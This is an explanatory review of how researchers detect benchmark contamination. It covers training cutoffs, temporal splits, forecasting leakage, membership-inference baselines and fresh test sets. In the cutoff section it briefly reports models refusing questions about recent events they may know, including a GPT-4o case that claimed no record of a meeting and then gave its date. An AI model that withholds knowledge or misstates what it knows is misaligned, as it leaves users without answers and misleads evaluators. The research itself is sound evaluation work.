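Detectors can also give misleading results on texts from their own training data. Binoculars flags text that is unusually predictable to language models. Its models were trained on Wikipedia, so it may wrongly flag old articles just because they were in the training data. If researchers then set a stricter threshold, they will miss more of the AI-written new articles. A detector trained on examples labelled "human" and "AI" can have the opposite problem. If the old texts were among its human examples, it will make fewer mistakes on them than on unfamiliar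 writing, and the estimate of AI writing in new texts will be too high.

The best remedy is to test a detector only on texts outside its training data. Open Pangram caught about 90% of fully AI-generated English texts when the test included a benchmark that overlapped with its training data, and 73% without it. Visokay and colleagues calculate that using the higher figure would have made their estimate about 20% too low. Outsiders often can't check this for a commercial detector, because they don't know what it was trained on. They can still compare detectors that work in different ways. On 1.77 million old English pages, Open Pangram and Binoculars had 5,278 flagged pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected by chance, so they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

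The hardest change to rule out is that people now write more like language models. Someone who picks up "delve" from ChatGPT and uses it unaided looks like an AI user in a word count. Other writers now avoid such words, which has the opposite effect. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence of both effects and don't know which is stronger, but they believe each matters less than direct editing by AI. They are reassured that their estimate of 77% for papers from 2025 is close to the result of a survey by the publisher Wiley in the middle of that year, in which over 70% of respondents used AI for help with writing. This is fairly weak support, because someone who sometimes uses AI for writing may not have used it in a given paper.

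Old texts can't show how human writing has changed since, so researchers need new texts written under supervision to rule out AI use. One benchmark that Visokay and colleagues used contains 95 such texts. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could still be about 3%, which is the amount of drift that lowered the estimate from 8.9% to 6.5% in the example above. Several hundred texts would be enough to tell a 1% rate from a 3% rate, but researchers would have to collect new ones every few years as writing habits change.

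## How do we know when a model's training data ends?

Developers publish a model's training cutoff to tell users how current its answers are. Researchers often rely on the same date when they claim that a model has never seen a test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn against treating the cutoff as a guarantee, since a model's knowledge may extend a few months past it.

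### What a stated cutoff covers

Developers train a model in stages, and the data for each stage can have a different age. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer turns it into a useful assistant with smaller sets of examples, ratings and exercises. Customers may later fine-tune it, i.e., train it further on their own data. Paleka and colleagues point out that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, in which case user ratings collected later can add some newer information to the model. Anthropic (2026) lists synthetic data from other models among the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and says the mix may include users' feedback and bug reports. If one of those other models has a later cutoff, its text can mention events too recent to appear in the web data.

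Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a training data cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the first as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but the model was trained on data up to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* A researcher who wrote a test in April 2025 and checked only the reliable cutoff would wrongly conclude that Haiku 4.5 could not have been trained on it.

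The two dates can differ because training data contains relatively little about the last months before a cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years, in follow-up reports, court rulings, encyclopedia edits and passing mentions. A crawl made a month after an election contains only the earliest of this writing, so a model may learn little about the election even though its training data includes that month.

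### Which version does the model fit best?

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff in *Dated Data*. They defined it separately for each source, as the date of the version that best matches the model. Wikipedia suits the method because it keeps every past version of its articles. The team took about 5,000 of the most-edited articles and collected the version current in each month from April 2016 to April 2023.

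They then measured each model's perplexity, which is how badly it predicts a text, on the opening of every version. If the model gives each correct next word a one-in-20 chance, its perplexity is 20. A low value suggests that the model trained on the same words or very similar ones. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

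Three families of models trained on the Pile, a public corpus, had their lowest perplexity for March 2020, as expected, because the Pile's Wikipedia dump is from that month. RedPajama, a later model, fits the Wikipedia of mid-2019 best, but its training data includes a dump from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched that training data for copies of the articles and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. Over 80% of the copies matched versions from before 2023.

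A model can train on many copies of the 2019 wording of a Wikipedia article and only one of the 2023 wording. One cause is that new Common Crawl releases contain a lot of old text. A release from 2023 includes many copies of old versions of Wikipedia articles, some from as far back as 2016. The other cause is that developers fail to remove near-duplicates. C4's makers tried to keep only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, but the corpus still contains a pair of documents that differ only in their spacing. RefinedWeb, another web corpus, excludes wikipedia.org, but a model trained only on RefinedWeb still fits the Wikipedia of about January 2020 because other sites had copied the articles.

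Deliberate repetition can counteract this. The Pile's makers included their Wikipedia dump three times, and the best-fit date for one model was earlier in a version trained without the repeats.

An effective cutoff of this kind identifies the version that dominates the training data, which helps someone judge whether a chatbot's tax advice is stale. It doesn't identify the newest text in the data. RedPajama's best fit is 2019, but its training data included the March 2023 Wikipedia dump, so a quiz based on Wikipedia's account of 2022 would be a bad test for it. The method also requires the probabilities a model assigns to each word, so outsiders generally can't apply it to closed commercial models.

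### Asking about dated events

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) needs only a model's answers. It has 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. A typical question asks for the date on which the actor Adan Canto died. The researchers used software to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports, then selected a fifth of them by hand, rejecting those that a model could answer before the event, such as the date of a religious holiday. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one.

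An algorithm then looks for change points, which are dates when the average score shifts. It divides the timeline into periods, each with its own average, and adds another division only if this improves the fit by more than a set penalty. Scores for xAI's Grok-4 average about 1.7 until late 2024 and then fall sharply, which is consistent with its stated cutoff of November 2024. Scores for Claude Sonnet 4 have two change points, averaging 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards.

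Pęzik and colleagues call such dates partial cutoffs and suggest that they may correspond to different stages of training. For Sonnet 4, the developer might have finished pretraining on data from early 2023 and added a smaller amount of newer text later. However, 12 of the 35 models in the paper have their first change point in February 2023, and those 12 come from nine developers, which are unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same month. The questions may become harder in March 2023, or the public web may have changed in a way that affected all the models. Partial cutoffs are therefore weak evidence about how a developer trained a model, though they are good evidence that the model's knowledge is uneven.

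Refusals also make a cutoff harder to estimate. Developers train models to decline questions about recent events, so a model may score low on events it knows about. Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after its second change point. Paleka and colleagues give a possible example of a model declining a question it could answer. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 said it had no record of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They don't treat this as proof, because in October newspapers had already discussed a possible visit, and the model could have guessed the day.

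Asking a model for its own cutoff is even less reliable. Grok-4's answer was late 2023, about a year too early, and the answer from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was September 2021, almost three years before its stated cutoff. Even a correct answer may not come from the training data. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) notes that the software used to format conversations for Meta's Llama models inserts a line giving the cutoff as December 2023, which a model can repeat.

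### How far apart are the dates?

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, November 2026) reports newer measurements. The researchers wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial and economic facts in China and the United States, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts flat, slopes down and ends flat. The measured cutoff is the first month at the lower level.

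The first four measured dates in the table below come from Pęzik and colleagues, whose online results include models newer than their paper. The other five come from Li and colleagues.

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | September 2024 | June and October 2024 |
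| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | August 2025 | August 2022 and January 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 (reliable), July 2025 (training data) | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
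| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

When a model's measured cutoff is well before its stated one, it usually means that the model's knowledge fades gradually. Opus 4.5 has a stated cutoff of August 2025, but its average score falls from 1.50 on events from December 2024 to 1.09 for January 2025, 0.62 for February and 0.21 for March, and is almost zero from June. Refusals may account for part of the decline. The largest gap that Pęzik and colleagues discuss is for GPT-OSS-120B, whose score drops in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff.

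A measured cutoff later than the stated one is more worrying for anyone who builds tests. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, but the model's accuracy does not fall to its lower level until June. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the questions, and the middle 90% of the estimates fell in June, so Astra very probably has some knowledge of May. The evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker because the estimates range from March to June, and March would be consistent with its stated cutoff of 16 February.

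The measured date also depends on the kind of fact. For Haiku 5.5, it is March 2026 for market trends, June for industry news, and August for economic and policy news. August is two months after the stated cutoff, which may be partly because some economic facts were easier to predict than the question writers thought.

Researchers also define the measured cutoff in different ways. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions about January, 60% about February, 30% about March, 15% about April and 5% about each later month. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) uses the last period in which accuracy stays above the midpoint between the model's normal level and chance. If the normal level is 80% and chance is zero, the midpoint is 40% and the cutoff is February. *HindsightBench* (2026) uses the last month in which the recall rate is above 10%, which would be April. It gives no cutoff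 for small models that merely guess, because their scores never drop sharply, which would imply that their knowledge never ends.

No such rule can show that the training data has ended. Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 37.0% of the questions about January 2025 and 27.2% of those about February, where guessing would give 25%. Yet it trained on data up to July, so the last five months had little effect on its scores. A test from April 2025 could still have been in that data, and a model may memorize a widely copied set of questions while learning little else about the month. A measured cutoff can therefore show that a stated date is too early, but it can't show that a test was absent from the training data.

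### Which date should a test postdate?

The best cutoff date to use is the release date of the exact version under test. Paleka and colleagues call it a strict upper bound, because most developers leave a model unchanged once they release it. If too few questions are that recent, they suggest adding a few months to the stated cutoff. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a three-month margin would end in mid-May 2026, which is too early because the measured cutoff is June. Its release date, 9 July, is late enough. Waiting for the release date now adds little delay, as Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with a June cutoff.

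The release date also works for models without a stated cutoff. *Re-Search* (2026) uses a behavioural estimate of December 2024 as the cutoff for one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That estimate is a reasonable guide to what the model can recall, but its training data could still include a test from early 2025.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a researcher can keep the original file and be sure that nothing has changed. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer could update it under the same name, so Pęzik and colleagues consider its release date less reliable. Researchers should record the full version name and avoid testing through a consumer app, because the app may add newer facts to the conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's stated cutoff was November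 2024.

*WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, excludes a question for any model whose cutoff falls after the question opened, even if the answer only became known after the cutoff, because the training data may already contain relevant reporting. When every available question predates the model's release, researchers can use a temporal split instead.

Live search removes the guarantee that a new test gives, and restricting the search by date doesn't reliably restore it. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to pages from between January and September 2024, and it returned a page dated January that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Researchers also can't rule out a leak by reading the model's reasoning, because a model may use a remembered outcome without mentioning it, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) acknowledges. Researchers who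 want the guarantee have to turn search off and use questions written after the model's release. If they want to test a model with search, they can ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes.

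## Can dates reveal that a model has seen the test?

If a model has memorized old test questions, it should do worse on new ones. A temporal split checks for this drop by comparing the model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff. The method needs only a long series of dated questions of the same kind, so outsiders can use it on closed models without seeing the training data. Programming contests publish such questions all year round.

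### The first temporal splits

Soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Horace He tried it on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* by giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 8,100 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and about 840 puzzles from Project Euler, a website for mathematical programming. Both models had a training cutoff of September 2021, and neither solved any Project Euler puzzle from after that date.

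Harder problems could produce the same pattern, so the team looked for a second sign of memorization by counting how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. A widely copied problem is more likely to be in the training data. Among Codeforces problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on the widely copied ones, even after the team allowed for the site's difficulty ratings. The odds of passing a test case rose by 4.5% with each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count. Among later problems, the count made no difference. If GPT-4 had done better only because people copied easier problems more often, it should have done better on widely copied problems after the cutoff too.

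On Project Euler, the count had a much larger effect of 47.8% before the cutoff. There were no correct answers to analyse after the cutoff, so the effect's disappearance is uninformative. The Codeforces problems also changed over time, with the median length of their public test inputs rising from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. Roberts and colleagues accept that some unmeasured factor could have affected both the problems and the scores.

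*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) made the temporal split a routine part of testing. It tagged 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 with their dates, so that users could test each model only on problems from after its cutoff. Scores dropped most steeply for a coding model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2023. Its base version solved about 60% of the problems from May 2023 on the contest site LeetCode and almost none of those from September. GPT-4o's scores fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, around its stated cutoff. Codestral, a French model, solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

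Over the same months, the LeetCode scores of GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models did not change sharply, so September's problems were probably not much harder than May's. Every model's scores on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, also stayed fairly level. DeepSeek's training data may therefore have included many LeetCode problems but few from AtCoder.

*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found a similar contrast between programming languages. GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the Java tasks from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, its success rate dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, its success rates were low before the cutoff and stayed about the same after it. This pattern fits memorization, but the low OCaml and Haskell scores had little room to fall, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the one between contest sites.

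### What a drop can mean

A drop in accuracy on questions written after a model's training cutoff may mean that the model memorized the older questions. But the newer questions may also be harder, or depend on facts that the model had no chance to learn. If a model can't name the winner of an election held after its cutoff, that isn't evidence that it had seen the test's questions about earlier elections. Contest problems mostly avoid the problem of missing facts, because solving them takes little knowledge of recent events.

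Human contestants' scores can help show whether a model did better on an older test because it had memorized the problems or because they were easier. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. It assumed that a model that matched the top 5% of contestants in one year, for example, should match the top 5% in the other. Many models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 contest than this rule predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40 points better. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data. The correction isn't perfect, since a problem that is harder for people need not be harder for a model. Few other benchmarks have human scores for every year.

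A model may have seen a test even if its score doesn't drop on questions published after its cutoff. Suppose a model could solve 50% of the old questions and 60% of the new ones without having seen any of them, because the new ones are easier. If memorization raises its score on the old questions to 60%, the two scores match, even though a sixth of its correct answers on the old questions came from memory. The comparison can also fail if the model's effective cutoff is later than the stated one, because the model may then have seen some of the new questions too.

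### Questions that hide the drop

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that whether a drop appears can depend on how researchers write their questions. They began with 20,277 physics and mathematics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from 1,098 of the papers into 1,643 questions, each with a single correct answer that took at least five steps to reach. They then tested eight models on these questions, two each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

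Models scored an average of 2.19 points higher on theorems from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78. Developers often train on such papers, so one might expect the later scores to be lower. In physics, all eight models did better after their cutoffs, by an average of 3.6 points. In mathematics, six did better and two did worse, with an average rise of 0.8 points. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results (eight models in two subjects) as independent when all the models answered the same questions.

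The researchers also made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five important terms from each paper's abstract. On 400 of the same papers, three models' scores fell after the cutoff by 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points. These falls could be chance, because the standard error of the difference would be about two points if the 2,000 blanks were split evenly around the cutoff, and larger if blanks from the same abstract tend to be similarly difficult. The evidence of a fall is stronger for a second set of blanks, made from the mathematics papers behind an earlier benchmark called RealMath. On those, three other models' scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

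Rewording old questions had a similar effect to writing new ones. The team had o4-mini reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the names, setting and test values but keeping the algorithm that solves each problem. A problem about matching parentheses might become one about square brackets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose scores drop on the original problems, no longer showed a clear drop on the reworded ones. This suggests that memorization caused much of the original drop, since harder problems should have stayed harder after rewording. The team could not repeat the experiment with DeepSeek's coding model, which had the steepest drop, because DeepSeek had retired it.

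The third experiment used multiple-choice questions about news events listed on Wikipedia. After rewording, GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, and GPT-4's drop of 1.0 became a rise of 2.8. GPT-4o-mini still dropped by 5.0 points, compared with 7.6 before. Some drop should remain for these questions, because a model whose training data doesn't cover an event can't answer a reworded question about it either.

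To find out why rewriting matters, the researchers used OLMo 2, a small open model with public training data. They chose 40 papers from that data and wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one rewritten question about each. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much the model's probability of giving an answer would change if a particular training document had been given more weight. Out of 10,000 documents, the source paper was the most influential for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions (77.5%) but only 7 of the 40 rewritten ones (17.5%). The difference is large even for such a small sample. However, a fill-in-the-blank question copies the abstract almost word for word, and this shared wording alone could raise the source's rank. The experiment doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without the paper.

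One weakness of *Test of Time* is the unexplained rise in scores. The researchers suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the questions easier. If the later questions were three points easier, they could hide a three-point benefit from memorization. Another common objection is likely to be that o4-mini wrote the questions, judged the answers and was also one of the eight models. This is less serious, because any favouritism towards its own answers would probably raise its scores by about the same amount before and after the cutoff.

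*Test of Time* explicitly does not treat level scores across a temporal split as proof of a clean test. A split meant to detect memorization should therefore use questions in their original wording. Rewriting the questions makes it harder for the model to use what it memorized, so rewritten questions are worse for detection but may measure ability more fairly.

### When averages hide a drop

In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied a time split to 322 contest problems in which a program has to query hidden information before it can answer. For each of six models, they averaged the scores on all problems from a given year onwards, then moved the starting year forward. They found that the averages changed gradually, without the sudden drop that memorization might cause.

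But averaging over all later years can make a sudden drop look gradual. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from each year between 2020 and 2023, and 30% of those from 2024 and 2025, with the same number of problems every year. Its average from 2020 onwards is 50%. Moving the start forward one year at a time gives 48%, 45%, 40%, 30% and 30%, although the yearly score halved between 2023 and 2024. The team also used the same calendar years for every model instead of splitting at each model's own cutoff. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the models had not memorized older problems.

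### How much does memory add?

Researchers often test a model's forecasting by backtesting, which means asking it about past events as if they had not happened yet. The model may do well simply because its training data contained the outcomes, a form of temporal leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that comparing scores on events before and after the model's training cutoff can't measure how much leakage raises the scores.

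They score forecasts by squared error, so a 40% forecast for an event that happens has an error of (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. They then compare this with the error of a crowd forecast made before the event. In their first experiment, five leading models answered only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized the answers. When the researchers split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. This is probably because a model knows most about the world as it was around its cutoff, and that knowledge becomes less useful over time. In an ordinary backtest, the same pattern would look like leakage.

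More questions would not solve the problem. For events before the cutoff, researchers can observe only the model's actual error, which combines two unknowns:

actual error = honest error − benefit from leakage

If a model's test error is 0.15, there may have been no leakage, or leakage may have lowered the error from, say, 0.25. To tell which, researchers need outside information about what the error would have been without leakage.

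A model's training cutoff date can partly reveal whether it has seen the test. If the model's error without memorized outcomes would change smoothly over time, and the outcomes it memorized stop at the cutoff, then a sudden jump in error at that date measures the leakage there. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It requires an accurate cutoff and can't measure leakage years earlier without further assumptions. The jump may also be smaller than the leakage at earlier dates, because training data usually contains little about the last months before a cutoff.

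A second model can also serve as a control, if it has not seen any of the outcomes and its knowledge goes stale at the same rate. The estimate is then

benefit from leakage = target's rise in error − control's rise in error

where each rise is from before the target's cutoff to after it, on comparable questions. If the target's error rises by 0.06 and the control's by 0.04, leakage accounts for 0.02. A poor control can make an honest model look guilty. When the researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control for a much newer Qwen model, the estimate came out at 0.055, but with GPT-5, a better match, they found no significant leakage.

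Even a vague memory of an outcome can improve a forecasting score a lot. If a model with no memory of an event that happened would give it a 40% chance, and a vague memory moves that forecast halfway to 100%, the new forecast is 70%. The squared error falls by three quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09. In general, a memory that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error. Zhang and Stadie use this formula to explain the results of *Test of Time*. Rewording a question makes the memory harder to use, so w falls and the score improves less.

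To check their methods, the researchers planted a leak. They trained two copies of an open Qwen model on nearly identical documents about 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's documents gave the outcomes. One document per question lowered that copy's error by about 0.01, 16 documents lowered it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. At the simulated cutoff, error jumped by 0.052 for the copy with the leak and by 0.012 for the other. The method detected the leak but overstated its average benefit, which was 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The copy that saw them became too ready to predict "no", so it did worse on later questions, which made the jump larger.

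Among released models, the method detected one sign of leakage in forecasting. GPT-5.5's advantage over two earlier OpenAI models, which made their forecasts before the events, fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). This result needs repeating, because only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff and a comparison with models from other companies gave a statistically insignificant drop of 0.034. With GPT-5 as the control, the researchers found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious in a plain before-and-after comparison. But those tests could reliably detect only benefits of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model, and the heaviest dose in the planted leak produced a benefit of only 0.063.

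The results on LiveCodeBench, which had grown to 1,055 problems, are clearer. Compared with models with 2025 cutoffs, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model's rate dropped significantly at any of the other five dates tested. A change in problem difficulty would have affected the comparison models too, so memorization is the most likely explanation.

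### New questions with old twins

All these methods assume that a question is as new as its publication date. Balunovic and colleagues try to ensure this by testing models within hours or days of a mathematics contest. Yet they found that eight of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME had already appeared online in similar form, as had one of the 30 in the 2025 HMMT.

The problems with older twins were mostly easy, and the team concluded that they had not affected the overall results. Strong models would probably have solved them anyway. But the eight problems could add up to 27 points out of 100 to a weaker model's score. *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, still uses AIME 2025 because its date reduces the risk of contamination for models with earlier cutoffs. The contest took place on 6 and 12 February 2025, so a model with a 2024 cutoff can't have trained on the contest papers themselves,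 but it could have trained on the older twins.

A temporal split is also less sensitive when some of the "new" questions have earlier versions. If a model has memorized those versions, its score on questions from after the cutoff is too high, and the drop looks smaller than it should. A web search for similar questions is therefore worth doing before calling a benchmark clean, although it will miss earlier versions in books or on private sites.

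### Telling old text from new

Membership tests try to detect directly whether a model trained on a given text, for example by checking whether the text is unusually easy for the model to predict. To evaluate such a test, researchers need texts that the model trained on and texts that it didn't, and dates seem to provide both. The WikiMIA collection uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as the seen texts and pages about events from 2023 onwards as the unseen ones. It is meant for models trained between those dates.

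But old and new pages differ in many other ways. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built a simple program that classifies pages by their words alone, without using the model. It identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's seen pages while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. At the same error rate, the best published membership test identified only 43.2%. Even a rule that checks whether a page mentions any date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%.

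A good result on WikiMIA therefore doesn't show that a membership test can detect training data, because the test may only be detecting old text. Some of these tests may still work, but WikiMIA can't show which. Das and colleagues found that programs of this kind beat the best membership tests on all eight collections they examined. In six of the collections, the seen and unseen texts came from different periods. For the other two, their creators had gathered the two groups slightly differently.

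Bringing the dates closer together reduces the problem. One collection used scientific papers from February 2023 as seen texts and from March 2023 as unseen ones. The March papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a file name linked to a conference with a March deadline. But these clues were little help in identifying the February papers. With a 1% error rate, the word-based program found 2.7% of them and the best membership test found 2.5%. Guessing would be expected to find 1%, so with dates this close, the membership test had little success for date clues to explain.

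Moving the dividing line to a later year doesn't help. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) points out that WikiMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA, changes only the dividing line and probably has the same flaw. Das and colleagues recommend using models trained on corpora with a proper held-out portion, such as the Pile. If developers choose that portion at random, the seen and unseen texts have the same mix of dates, and a program that only recognizes old text will do no better than chance.

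### Checks that need no date

Another way to look for memorization is to write a new version of an old test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. They had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. A model that had memorized GSM8k should do worse on GSM1k.

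Comparing a model's scores on the old and new problems only works if the two sets are equally difficult. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 of the new problems and 4.07 of the old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Other people saw four old problems and one new one, and picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The researchers also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data all predated GSM8k, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. This last check relies on dates, although the comparison itself does not.

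Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Scores dropped most consistently among Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models, while the leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. But memorization had not entirely replaced ability, since Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

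The leading models may have trained on GSM8k too. Mistral's largest model showed no drop on the new version, unlike the company's smaller ones, and Mistral probably didn't remove the test from only one model's training data. The researchers think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. A new version of a test can therefore show that a model's score on the original is fair, which matters more to most users, but not that the model never saw the original.

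Test makers can also keep their questions private. The GSM1k team did so at first, promising to publish the set by June 2025 or once three unrelated open models reached 95%, whichever came first. But anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to its developer's servers. The team believed that developers don't usually train on such questions, but held back a few extra problems in case they did. Balunovic and colleagues also object that outsiders can't verify the results of private tests and that the owners may give some companies access but not others. Good questions are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors, whereas the MathArena team spent about $2,000 running more than 50 models on existing contests.

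Fresh contest problems are best for comparing new models in mathematics or programming, since they are cheap and anyone can repeat the test. Their main disadvantage is that contests are small. With 30 problems, a 10-percentage-point difference between two models is only three problems. In subjects without regular contests, such as medicine or law, a private test is usually more practical. If a well-known benchmark was released all at once, a temporal split is impossible, so writing a new version is the best way to find out whether its scores are too high. Temporal splits are most useful for checking past results, because researchers can apply them to years of existing questions at almost no cost. These checks should include at least one model with a different cutoff, so that a change in the questions isn't mistaken for memorization.

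## Can a model be trained to know nothing after a chosen year?

Researchers can train a model only on text older than the test questions, instead of looking for questions newer than the model. If all the training data predates an event, the model can't have memorized what happened, so its answer must come from reasoning or guessing. Economists use such models to test forecasting methods on past events. Other researchers use them to find out how much a language model can do beyond its training text.

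### Look-ahead bias

On 5 September 2019 the video-conferencing company Zoom held a call with investors. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave the text of the call to Meta's Llama 2 and asked it to predict the company's risks for 2020. The model's answer mentioned the "COVID-19 pandemic", a name nobody had used in 2019. When they repeated the test with other companies' calls from that autumn, "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers.

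Economists call this look-ahead bias. It is a form of temporal leakage, and it can make a backtest look too good. Sarkar and Vafa define the bias by splitting an outcome into two parts:

outcome = what the information available at the time predicts + surprise

The clearest test of whether a model has used later information is to have it forecast an event that was almost impossible to predict at the time, such as a very close election. Nothing known beforehand can be correlated with the unpredictable part of the outcome, so if the model's forecasts are correlated with it, the model must have used later information. Sarkar and Vafa gave a model short biographies of candidates for the US House of Representatives in races decided by 0.5% to 2% of the vote. It picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time, when a forecaster without later information would have done little better than a coin toss.

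Telling a model to ignore later events does not remove the bias. Hiding the company's name does not remove it either, because a model could still identify 70% of the firms from censored extracts of their calls. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that instructions to ignore later events are especially unreliable when the later knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. For example, a model told to forget the pandemic might avoid the word but still rate Zoom's prospects highly.

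The size of the bias varies a lot between datasets, so a researcher can't assume that a bias measured on one kind of forecast applies to another. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gave Llama 3.3 only a firm's name, its stock symbol and a date, and measured how much probability the model put on "up" or "down" instead of "unknown". On days with news about a firm's stock, the model put at least 95% on "up" and "down" combined in about 23% of cases, and almost everything on "unknown" in about 42%. For earnings calls, it put less than 20% on "up" and "down" combined in 96.3% of cases.

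### Models with yearly cutoffs

The more thorough remedy is to keep later text out of the training data. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of chat models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They trained the underlying models on dated web snapshots, news and scientific papers. The example requests and responses available for teaching models to follow instructions are modern, so the team screened them with GPT-4.1. They kept only the examples that GPT-4.1 classified with full confidence as needing no knowledge from after 1999.

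The researchers then asked each model to complete lists of US presidents and sentences about major events, such as the financial crisis of 2008. The models got 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events right when the answer fell within their cutoff. They got none of the 73 later presidents or 76 later events right. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the models also miss facts that they must have read many times. Every version with a cutoff from 2015 onwards named George W. Bush instead of Barack Obama as the winner of the 2008 election. Such a model could also have read a few stray articles about a later president and still fail to name him.

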